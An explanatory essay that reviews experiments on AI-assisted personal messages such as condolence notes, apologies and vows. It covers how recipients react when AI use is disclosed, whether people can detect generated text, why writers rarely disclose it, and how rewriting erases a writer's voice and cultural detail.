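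The most likely explanation for the improvement is cheerful language. When one partner used more suggestions, the other began to write more positively too, even in messages typed from scratch. In a second experiment, each of 291 pairs received upbeat suggestions, gloomy suggestions, Google's suggestions or none. Gloomy suggestions led to gloomier conversations than upbeat suggestions or Google's. But conversations with Google's suggestions were not measurably warmer than those without any, so the benefit looks fragile.

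These were stock phrases from before the current generation of language models, exchanged by strangers with no relationship at stake. Tom would get little from "So sorry to hear that!", and he would expect more from Ruth than an online worker expects of an assigned partner. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, also describes an experiment in which people blamed the AI when an assisted conversation went badly. That might spare a friendship some damage, but it might equally excuse the sender for a message they chose to send.

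### Comfort that a machine supplied

The strongest evidence that generated words can comfort people comes from experiments in which a program wrote the whole reply. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tried to separate the effect of the words from the effect of who people thought had written them. People described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers told each person that the reply came from a human or from AI, and half the time this was false.

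*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean university statistics course page, reruns the analysis on the researchers' data, which cover about 455 people. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

| How the person felt | AI wrote it | A human wrote it | Told it was AI | Told it was human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Understood | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| Connected to whoever replied | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

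People felt more heard when AI wrote the reply, but less heard when they believed AI had written it. The two effects are about the same size, and they essentially cancel out, according to USC (2024), the researchers' university. People who knew they were reading a chatbot's reply felt about as well heard as people who knew they were reading a human's. For connection, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.93 points and the chatbot's wording raised them by only 0.64, so an openly labelled AI reply may create slightly less connection than a human one, though the gap could be due to chance.

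The two effects are also independent and add together, so people felt most heard when they received a chatbot's words and believed a person had written them. Tom would be in that position if Ruth sent the generated note and said nothing. The experiment supports both the defenders' claim that he would be comforted and the critics' claim that part of his comfort would rest on a mistake.

The human replies in this experiment came from untrained strangers. The chatbot stuck to emotional support, while the humans more often offered practical suggestions, which may do less to make people feel heard. Yin, like the researchers in CNA's article, thinks people could learn the chatbot's approach. Someone who did could then comfort a partner without the chatbot.

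*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants shared an emotional experience and read an AI-generated reply. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that AI had. Participants found the same replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Some who believed this suspected, without prompting, that the human had used AI, and they felt less empathy and support. This last finding is closer to Ruth's case than anything in the Bing Chat experiment, because these participants suspected that a person had written to them with help.

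The label made almost no difference to replies that only showed an understanding of what the person felt, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, written by the institute of one of the researchers. It mattered more when the reply claimed to share the feeling or to care, as condolence notes mostly do. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an instant one from AI, and some waited just to have a human read what they had written, with no reply at all. Based on the results, Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that the emotional connection may begin to disappear as people come to assume that AI wrote every message.

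A January 2026 follow-up complicates this. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants, without misleading them, to choose a reply from a pile marked "human" or one marked "AI". Participants imagined painful situations, such as finding that a father had died just before a long-delayed talk. They chose the human pile 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in three studies. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic and comforting, and thought more effort had gone into them.

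In the first two studies, university students working as research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI led on empathy by more than 0.8 points out of 7. In the third, the researchers used human replies that earlier work had selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders, and the lead shrank to about 0.2. So the AI's advantage is mostly over ordinary writers, the people its defenders want to help. Wenger and colleagues then ran a fourth study with situations from the participants' own lives. They call the overall pattern a paradox because people prefer a human even though they are more satisfied with the AI.

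This may be less of a paradox than it looks, since someone can want a friend's attention and also notice that the friend writes badly. The finding about effort is harder to reconcile with the economists' theory. Participants who knew that a program had written a reply, with almost no effort, still credited it with more effort than the students' replies. Perhaps they were judging how the text read rather than how much work went into it. Such a reader might reward Ruth for a polished note that took her ten seconds.

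These experiments apply to cases where someone makes a one-line request and the program supplies the content. They offer little evidence about a dyslexic friend who asks for a tidier version of his own letter. All the replies also came from strangers or machines, so no participant had a friend's attention to lose. Defenders of this view can cite the experiments as evidence that generated words comfort people, but not that they bring two people closer.

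### An apology in a second language

The fairest test of the access argument is a case its defenders would choose. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies in which participants read about a conflict at work and an apology from a colleague with a different first language. Some were told that the colleague had used AI tools, such as translation or sentence completion, to write the apology, but its text was the same in each case.

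When participants knew about the tools, they thought the apology less genuine and were less willing to forgive, whether or not the colleague admitted using them. Asscher told Zahn that he would expect the same of eulogies and wedding vows, because people see machines as less capable of emotional work. If readers doubt even a foreign colleague who needed help with the language, a sympathetic reason for using AI protects the sender less than defenders hope.

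The study compares a fluent apology written with help to an identical one written without it. This is good experimental practice, but it leaves out the benefit that access is meant to provide, because a colleague who struggles with the language couldn't write the second apology. Without help, he could only write a clumsy apology, which a reader might find touching or misread as curt, or not apologize at all. If the wronged colleague would forgive an assisted apology less readily than an unassisted one, but more readily than silence, the tools still did some good. The conflicts were also imagined, and the studies predate the time when most office workers had used a language model.

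Glikson and Asscher found one exception. When the colleague had three AI tools available and chose to use only one, the apology seemed as authentic as one written without AI. They think using only one tool suggests that the final wording stayed close to what the person meant. That would favour translation and correction over having AI draft the whole message, and it fits the difference between Ruth's spelling correction and her one-line request.

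Readers don't always distinguish between degrees of AI help. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated identical advice as less empathic when the label credited AI, and equally so when it credited a human working with AI. Perhaps they couldn't tell from "human + AI" who had done what, whereas someone who turns down two tools out of three has clearly done some of the work themselves.

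People also responded much better to openness about help in Qin and colleagues' video calls than in the imagined apologies. The English speakers saw the notice about the translation tool while their partners were searching for a word, so they knew what the tool was for, and most were sympathetic. A reader who learns that an apology involved AI has to guess whether the writer needed help with English or wasn't sorry. A friend with dyslexia could settle that for Tom in one sentence, by telling him that they had help with the words but not with the memories.

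## Whether recipients notice and mind

When someone discloses that AI helped word a personal message, the recipient may appreciate the explanation or quietly think less of the sender. Psychologists use the term "disclosure penalty" for the drop in a reader's opinion of a text or its sender on learning that AI was used. The penalty can occur only if the recipient finds out, and someone who would mind a great deal may never suspect anything.

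### Love letters and computer code

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, a University of Kent paper by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, reports six studies that asked 3,935 British participants for their opinions of people who use tools such as ChatGPT. Using AI often made a worse impression whatever the task, but the effect was much larger for personal tasks, such as writing a love letter, an apology or wedding vows, than for practical ones, such as programming or planning someone's day. Participants saw someone who generated a love letter as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy.

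Participants also thought less of the work itself. The penalty remained when the writing was good, when the person admitted to using AI, when they gave good reasons for using it, and even when they had used it for only part of the task and finished the work themselves. An earlier version of *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, with five of the studies, attributes the penalty to the missing effort, which participants took as a sign that the person cared less about the task and that the result was less their own. Employers in Spence's model similarly take education as a sign of ability.

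These participants judged people described to them and had not received anything from those people. An onlooker knows only that the groom used ChatGPT for his vows, while the bride knows him well, which could make her more forgiving or make the discovery worse. The University of Kent mentions a widely shared Reddit post by a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used AI to generate his vows. The post doesn't show how common that reaction is, because people who don't mind usually don't post about it.

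Bingjie Liu, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, studied a situation closer to Ruth's with her co-authors Kang and Wei. They asked people to imagine that a good friend had replied to a message from them. When the friend had used AI to revise the reply, participants thought the friend had made less effort, and they were less satisfied with the friendship. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports that participants reacted about the same way when another person had helped the friend. Their ratings of the friend's effort, their satisfaction with the friendship, their uncertainty about it, and the appropriateness of the help didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of help.

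This agrees with the experiments on senders' guilt, in which senders felt as guilty when a friend secretly helped them as when a program did. Recipients also seem to mind any outside involvement in a message, rather than objecting mainly to machines.

Recipients may also be wrong to assume that an AI-assisted message took little effort. A later Ohio State University profile of Liu says that her research shows people often work harder at refining AI-assisted messages than at writing on their own. If so, recipients will sometimes think less of a friend who worked hard on the message.

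People who have used AI this way themselves can be more generous. All the participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* had asked AI how to handle a conversation. A few thought that someone who did the same with them was taking a shortcut, but most saw it as a sign of effort. One of them, Kelly, was touched to find out that her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her. "I almost wanted to cry right then," she said. Hers is one of the few accounts here of someone in a real relationship discovering the help. But Kelly's mother had asked for advice and may well have chosen the words herself, so Kelly, unlike the newlywed, had evidence that more thought had gone into the relationship.

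### How much help is too much

Most experiments compare a message written without AI to one that involved it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, by Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, instead varies how much AI involvement readers are told about. The researchers gave 261 Japanese participants four texts each. Participants read a text and rated its author. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited some percentage of it, from 0 to 100, and highlighted those sentences, and participants rated the author again. A language model had actually written all the texts, and the researchers had chosen the percentages at random.

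The more AI people believed a writer had used, the less favorably they judged the writer on every measure, from trustworthiness to their wish for further contact. Writers of an email to a friend after a long silence, a gratitude letter and a letter to a friend in hospital lost more trust, likability and apparent care than writers of factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry. Their apparent competence held up better.

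Going from no AI to all AI lowered an author's caring score by about 3 points on a scale 36 points wide, and writing a personal letter instead of a factual text also lowered it by about 3, whatever the percentage of AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* thus gives little support to the idea that a small share of AI is harmless in a personal letter. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter on learning that 10% of it involved AI. Still, in about two-thirds of the cases where participants called the use of AI appropriate or merely helpful, the share they had seen was below half.

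The complaints about style are harder to take at face value. In 132 comments, participants described the writing as mechanical, cold or unnatural. They had read the same sentences a few minutes earlier without knowing AI was involved, and the sentences they now found suspicious were no more artificial than the ones around them. Learning about the AI had presumably changed how the text sounded to them. The method may also exaggerate the effect, because participants answered the same questions again right after the disclosure and could easily guess that the researchers expected a change.

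People who rated themselves as better at using or recognising AI were more tolerant, so the penalty might shrink if that skill spreads. However, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a clear penalty among 547 participants, both for messages AI had wholly created and for those it had only assisted. The main exception is the second-language apologies in the previous section, where choosing one AI tool out of three did the sender no harm.

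### Less evidence, or bad evidence

A recipient who learns that a program helped write a note might conclude that the sender is cold, or only that the note tells them less about the sender than they had thought. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 399 participants, designed to distinguish these reactions.

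In the first, participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed the participant. Half the messages said that AI had helped with parts of them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write like that. The message's score is the warm rating divided by the sum of the two ratings. If a participant answers 8 for the warm person and 2 for the cold one, the score is 0.8, and the message is good evidence of warmth. At 0.5, the message isn't evidence either way.

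Apologies with a line mentioning AI were weaker evidence of John's warmth than apologies without it, and blame with the line was weaker evidence of his coldness. The second study added thank-you messages and boasts and asked directly how warm the sender seemed. AI help lowered warmth ratings for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame.

This is very close to what the economists predict, because a recipient learns less about the sender from a message that anyone could have produced. It also implies a better outcome for Ruth than the results from Kent do. On this account, Tom returns to the opinion he had of her before the note. That opinion is probably high after so many years, whereas a stranger would have little prior opinion of her.

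The AI line mentioned only "parts" of the message, however. People respond more harshly when they learn that a program wrote everything. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments, one participant who imagined a generated thank-you email from a close friend expected to be "very upset and hurt". Based on these studies, a kind message probably counts for less when AI helped write it, and can count against the sender when AI wrote all of it.

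### When nobody mentions AI

In all the studies described so far, the researchers told participants about the AI. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, of the University of Michigan, wanted to know what happens when nobody mentions it. In November 2024, for the first experiment in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, they asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a colleague giving feedback, or a stranger applying for work as a nanny or data analyst. ChatGPT had written all the emails.

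The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed only in what they learned about the writing. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, friendliness and intelligence. In the table, 0 is the average rating, and a difference of 1 is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
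|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email alone, word by word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex may have written it, or a chatbot may have | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated all of it | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use is very large by the standards of psychology. But people who heard nothing about AI liked Alex about as much as people who knew Alex had written every word. The small difference between 0.39 and 0.43 could easily be chance.

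The third group reveals how suspicious people become when someone reminds them. Zhu and Molnar assume that an unsure reader averages the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. If p is the chance that a chatbot wrote the email, then:

(1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94) = 0.13

This makes p about 19%, or 18% for the friend's thank-you email alone. The same calculation gives a p of zero for people who heard nothing. It seems they didn't consider the possibility without a reminder.

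Zhu and Molnar call the impressions in both groups "overly positive" because 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. That goes too far for the group with the reminder. The 46% counts anyone who edited even one message with ChatGPT in that time, even if they wrote nearly all their messages themselves, so the share of emails written entirely by a chatbot could well have been below 19%. The argument is much stronger for the group without a reminder, since the true share was certainly above zero.

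People were particularly trusting of those close to them. On average, they thought that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had.

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the pair repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants. The messages now included a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. The results were the same. Participants who were told nothing about AI credited the sender with as much mental effort as a known human writer. Among those who knew about the AI, lower estimates of the sender's effort and of how well the words reflected real feelings statistically accounted for the whole penalty.

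Molnar had expected heavy users of AI to be warier, but reports in The Conversation that people who used it at least every other day were no more suspicious than others when nobody mentioned AI. They judged known use slightly less harshly. Apparently they didn't infer from their own habits that other people might be using it too.

This is hard to apply to Tom because participants had never met Alex, so they had no earlier emails to compare with the one in front of them. Tom might find Ruth's sudden fluency odd even if no one else would. Whether friends notice therefore depends partly on how much of the writer's own manner remains in the generated text.

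### People who try to tell

In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of hosts on Airbnb, the website for renting rooms from strangers. The hosts had written every profile themselves, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), but participants trusted hosts less when they believed that AI had written the profile. This distrust arose when participants thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. When they thought all the profiles came from the same kind of source, they trusted the hosts equally. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect.

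The finding suggests a risk while some people use AI for personal messages and others don't. Recipients then have a reason to sort senders into two groups, and they may wrongly put a friend who wrote every word among the AI users. Zhu and Molnar's third group did something like this to a small degree. After a reminder of AI, and with no evidence that Alex had used it, they applied about a fifth of the full penalty. The second group's results show that the effect depends on somebody raising the subject, at least for emails from strangers.

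By 2023 programs could write convincing profiles, and Jakesch and colleagues tested whether people could spot them. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions of the kind people write for job, dating and accommodation sites. They correctly judged whether a person or a program had written the text 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They made consistent mistakes because they relied on the same misleading cues. They took the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although language models use both. A personal letter would probably contain both too, so a generated one is likely to pass as human-written.

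Later studies mostly agree. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Seventeen, with 2,285 participants, concluded that people could not reliably tell whether material was AI-generated, and six, with 916, concluded that they could. Text was the hardest to identify, with only two of 24 results clearly better than chance. In one of these, 21 women chatted online with a partner who might be a program. Those who knew this in advance identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. The group is tiny, but the result fits Zhu and Molnar's. Both suggest that much of people's apparent inability to recognise generated text comes from not considering that it might be generated.

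Even when readers consider whether AI wrote something, they can't always tell. Joos and colleagues had two AI models rewrite six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Their 214 participants first rated the posts without being told about AI, then judged which ones AI had rewritten. They were right 49% of the time and, when unsure, tended to assume a human author. On average, rewriting didn't change how trustworthy the posts seemed. But readers found posts more trustworthy when the models had been told to add an idea that wasn't in the original, even though the added idea was made up. A friend who knows the events described is better placed than a LinkedIn reader to notice an invented detail.

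People who often use language models for writing recognise generated text accurately, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), which tested readers on non-fiction articles in English. Those who rarely or never use them do badly and are overconfident. This is compatible with Molnar's finding that heavy users are no more suspicious, because the article readers knew they were looking for AI, whereas Molnar's participants thought they were giving their impression of Alex. An experienced user may be able to recognise generated text but not use that skill on a thank-you email from a friend.

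Outside the laboratory, readers do sometimes suspect AI use without prompting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which buyers accuse books about AI of being generated. It leaves open whether these buyers recognised generated text or wrongly accused human authors. They had paid for the books, and the subject would have put AI in their minds.

Writers can also adapt to avoid detection. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection before they wrote. Judges then compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned one, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. The advantage is small, but it came from a single warning, and a person who regularly sends generated messages to the same friend has more time to learn what to remove.

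### The advantage of saying nothing

Together, the two halves of the evidence leave Ruth with an awkward choice about whether to admit using AI. In Zhu and Molnar's study, senders who said nothing about AI use received an impression score of 0.43, while those who admitted generating the message received −0.94. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can seem more articulate without harming their reputation, "unless they admit that they used AI. And why would they?"

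One reason to admit using a model is the risk of being caught. Suppose being caught lowers the recipient's impression to −2, which is worse than the effect of admitting it. That figure is invented, since the experiments didn't include anyone being caught. For a single message, staying silent would still leave a better impression on average if the chance of being caught were below 56%. The chance is surely far lower than that for a stranger's cover letter.

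Friends exchange many messages, so the risk of exposure accumulates. If each generated message carried an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one discovery in twenty messages would be 64%. That discovery might also make the recipient doubt the other nineteen, and letters that the friend really did write. The experiments used one email each, so they can't measure these effects and probably make secrecy look safer than it is between people who know each other well.

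*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists considerations that might sway a writer, including how easily readers could detect the AI, the penalty under any rule for hiding it, how readers would react to disclosure, and whether other writers disclose. For a private message, nearly all of these discourage disclosure, because detection is unlikely, no rule applies, readers will react badly, and few other writers disclose. Earlier research cited in the paper found that writers are also much less likely to credit a program than a human helper. The remaining reasons to disclose are the writer's own sense of honesty and perhaps the guilt people report when they imagine sending an AI-written message without saying so.

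People were more likely to think AI assistance should be disclosed when they imagined being the reader than when they imagined being the writer, according to Fang, Wen and Lee (2026). For *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, they described a case of AI-assisted writing to each of 727 Americans, assigned each the role of reader or writer, and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the assistance. The odds that a participant thought disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower for writers than for readers. If half of readers thought disclosure necessary in a given case, only about one in six writers would.

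That figure is for cases in which the writer gave the program little guidance. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the program towards it, readers thought disclosure less necessary and writers thought it slightly more necessary, so the estimated gap between them almost disappeared. Readers and writers therefore disagree most about cases like Ruth's one-line request, where readers most want to be told and writers feel the least need to tell them. Perhaps a writer who has worked closely with a program is more aware of its contribution, while someone who has just accepted a paragraph hardly thinks of it as collaboration.

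The amount of effort the writer had made didn't significantly affect participants' answers, which is odd if people resent generated messages for the lack of effort. But the study used texts such as cover letters, tutorials and stories, and no letters between friends. People may feel entitled to know who wrote a tutorial because they have to rely on it, and entitled to know who wrote a love letter for quite different reasons.

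Honest writers might try to protect themselves by saying that they wrote every word. Some of the Japanese readers thought more highly of an author after learning that no AI was involved, but Zhu and Molnar's Alex gained nothing from the same assurance because readers had already assumed it. The assurance would help only once people grew suspicious, and by then anyone could give it, truthfully or not. This helps explain why AI is a hidden third party in the couples that Wang and Luppi describe, since each partner has a reason to keep quiet about using it and little reason to ask.

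### Readers who trusted more after being told

One recent experiment seems to point the other way. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to judge summaries of research papers. Some summaries were written by the papers' authors, some by a language model, and some by the authors and then edited by a model. Half the participants knew how each summary had been produced, and the rest had to guess. Those who guessed did no better than chance and classed only about one summary in ten as wholly generated.

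Participants who knew the source of a summary reported more trust in it than those who had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the edited summaries was 0.83 among those who knew and 0.28 among those who guessed. For human-written summaries, the averages were 0.78 and 0.38. When participants saw all three versions and knew their origins, they strongly preferred the edited one.

The researchers stress that people who knew the source trusted even the wholly generated summaries, but trust in those only rose from 0.51 to 0.54. Nearly all the gain went to texts that a person had written or drafted. The researchers had also asked the guessers to think about AI, which makes them more like the participants who heard that Alex's email might be generated than like ordinary readers. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the source can be better than wondering about it, but not that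 telling people is better than leaving them unsuspecting.

All 69 readers had used language models, and a summary of a machine-learning paper isn't supposed to express anyone's feelings. Less specialised readers usually react differently. Akpinar and colleagues cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in people and organisations. Still, Akpinar and colleagues' own result gives some hope to friends who are open about modest help. If Tom already wonders about Ruth's messages, he might be relieved to hear that she wrote the note and a program tidied it.

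### What a study of real friends would involve

Very little of this evidence concerns people who know each other. Most participants imagined a situation and judged a single message from an invented sender, so their judgments had no effect on a real relationship. The live chats with suggested replies were real conversations, but between strangers.

A better test would follow real pairs of friends or couples for six months, randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, both people would write as usual. In the second, one would have a writing assistant in their messaging app, and the other wouldn't know. In the third, the same assistant would add a small notice to any message it had written or changed. Detecting a modest difference in closeness, a fifth of a standard deviation, would take roughly 400 pairs in each group.

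Asking for consent by telling everyone that some messages might come from AI would create the suspicion the researchers wanted to measure. Senders and recipients could instead agree in advance that the app might gain or lose features, and learn the details at the end. Even so, it would be wrong to let people unknowingly receive generated condolences for an experiment, so senders would need to be able to switch the assistant off, and the researchers might exclude messages about bereavement.

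Each month, both people would report how close they felt, and the app would record how often they wrote and how much of each message the program wrote. Before anyone mentioned AI, recipients would also describe their friend's recent messages in their own words, which would show whether they had noticed a change. At the end, the researchers would tell the second group the truth and ask about the friendship again, immediately and a month later, when the first annoyance had passed.

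If those friendships recovered within the month, the penalties in the imagined cases would look exaggerated. If the pairs with visible notices wrote more often and felt closer than those without help, defenders of assisted writing would have the evidence they now lack. If the pairs with secret help drifted apart even though the recipients noticed nothing unusual in the messages, the result would support the critics' complaint about missing attention, which can't be tested by asking people how they feel about a label.

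## Whether assisted writing still sounds like its author

A writer's voice is made up of habits of wording, rhythm and stance. Tom would probably recognise an unsigned letter from Ruth by how she opens it, the words she overuses and the way she uses exclamation marks. The workers van Nuenen and colleagues interviewed tried harder to protect their voice than the appearance of effort. It is hard to judge by ear whether a voice survives a language model's help, because friends rarely analyse how someone writes and writers may be poor judges of their own writing.

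### Recognising a writer by habit

Linguists studied whether messages sounded like their supposed authors for criminal investigations long before language models existed. In the cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, the perpetrators imitated their victims' style in text messages to mislead the police (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*). An expert can compare a doubtful message with messages known to be the victim's.

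A program can make the same comparison for many writers at once. It processes known texts by, say, 50 people and builds a profile of each person's habits. Given a new text by one of the 50, it names the person whose profile fits best. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. If the program names the right author for 80% of people's original messages but only 30% of the same messages after an assistant has rewritten them, the rewriting has removed much of what made the writers recognisable. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, call this loss the idiolect erasure rate, an idiolect being one person's particular way of using a language:

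erasure rate = accuracy on original messages − accuracy on rewritten messages

In this example the rate is 50 percentage points.

Malik and Awan used two such programs. One counts short runs of letters and words, which can reveal favourite spellings or punctuation habits. The other, LUAR, is a neural network that turns each text into a point in space, with texts by the same person close together. It attributes a text to the author whose average point is nearest. To check that LUAR responds to style as well as subject, the researchers shuffled the words in each message. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%, while that of a program that mainly compares meanings fell only from 38.5% to 36%.

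### What rewriting removes

The study used three sets of texts, all older than today's language models: posts by 50 bloggers, emails by 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and news stories by 25 Reuters journalists. Qwen2.5, a small, freely available language model, rewrote the texts under three different instructions. The light instruction asked only for corrected grammar and spelling, the heavy one for clarity and professionalism, and the third for better writing that preserved the author's voice. The heavy instruction weakened the authors' voices the most.

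| Texts | Accuracy by guessing | Letter and word counts, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 2% | 81% → 42.5% | 81.5% → 15% |
| Work emails | 5% | 94% → 65% | 71% → 19% |
| News stories | 4% | 91% → 81% | 71% → 70% |

LUAR lost most of its ability to recognise bloggers and email writers but almost none of its ability to recognise journalists. Each journalist covered one subject, so a rewritten story about the oil market would still point to the journalist who covered oil. Tom could similarly recognise Ruth from the van and the driving lessons even if a program had replaced every phrase, but not from a polished note that mentioned neither.

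Heavy rewriting by the commercial models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash also lowered LUAR's accuracy on the blogs by about 60 points, so the use of a small model doesn't explain the result. The names at the bottom of emails don't explain it either. When Malik and Awan removed them, the programs were less accurate to begin with, but rewriting still lowered their accuracy by 30 and 39 points. Light correction lowered the accuracy of the letter and word counts by only 5 points on the blogs.

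Friends see many messages from each other, so the researchers also let LUAR pool several texts by one writer. With 20 bloggers to choose from, LUAR identified the writer every time from eight original posts. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%, however many it received. That is still ten times better than guessing, so the rewritten posts evidently keep some of the writer's style. Malik and Awan stress that they measured recognition by computers, and a friend may do better or worse.

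Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 true first-person stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. Asked to improve the stories while preserving their meaning, all three models shifted each of 13 measures of style in the same direction. On average, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and words such as "I" and "my" by 9%, while commas rose by two-thirds. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. A school-leaver's "I'm absolutely broken", about a breakup, became "I am absolutely broken".

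The rewritten stories also had fewer phrases like "I walked" and "I saw", fewer words like "because", and more phrases like "looking back". They read as if the writer had already made sense of what happened. A friend reading one might think the worst was over when it wasn't.

### Editing a generated draft

Writers might be able to put their voice back into a generated draft. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 people. From a list that included wedding vows and apology letters, they chose six kinds of writing in which their own style mattered to them. They wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini a few details, such as where the couple met, then spent at least two minutes making its draft of about 150 words sound like themselves.

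The changes were often small and personal. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", another replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", and someone cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added clichés of their own. Even typos brought the text closer to how the person normally wrote.

By LUAR's measure of writing style, editing moved the model's drafts about half a standard deviation closer to each person's unassisted writing. But the edited texts were still 1.4 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the writer's. They were also more like other participants' edited texts than like the writer's own unassisted writing. This seems to be because people changed different things but left the same parts of the drafts unchanged.

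Contrary to LUAR's scores, the participants thought their edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to edit a draft in future when style mattered, 20 would rather write alone, and three would use the draft as it was. The participants' ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24).

The participants weren't necessarily wrong. LUAR may give weight to patterns that nobody cares about. It also compared different kinds of text, so someone's edited vows might differ from their unassisted apology only because vows differ from apologies. Baumler told the University of Maryland, for *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), that researchers shouldn't "imply that the model knows what you sound like better than you do". But people who have just spent several minutes on a draft may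 stop noticing which phrases were never theirs.

A friend like Tom would be a better judge than either, but the researchers didn't ask the participants' friends to read anything. The details were also invented, and nobody received the letters. People might edit their vows more carefully if they were going to read them aloud at their own wedding.

### Many writers, one style

If people all leave the same parts of a model's draft unchanged, their writing starts to sound alike. A man whose father has just died might receive twenty good condolence notes and notice only when he reads them together that they are nearly identical.

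Even short suggestions can have this effect. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. As they typed, some participants, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, similar to the phrase Ruth's phone offers her.

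With AI suggestions, the Indian and American texts became more alike, and their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. A program correctly identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar doesn't explain this, because suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

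The Indian writers moved further towards the Americans' normal style than the Americans moved towards theirs, though both shifts were small. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Most people ignored these suggestions, but their descriptions still changed. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, also mentioned lamps, but wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and didn't mention the goddess.

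The tendency of assisted writing to become more alike is widespread, although a few essays can't show that anyone's culture is disappearing, and GPT-4o is now an old model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which language models made the style more uniform but preserved the core content. It also cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories, giving each writer a good reason to accept the help, but made the stories more alike as a group.

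### How the writer comes across

Readers form an impression of a person from their writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how AI help changes that impression, in five studies with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers, all in the UK.

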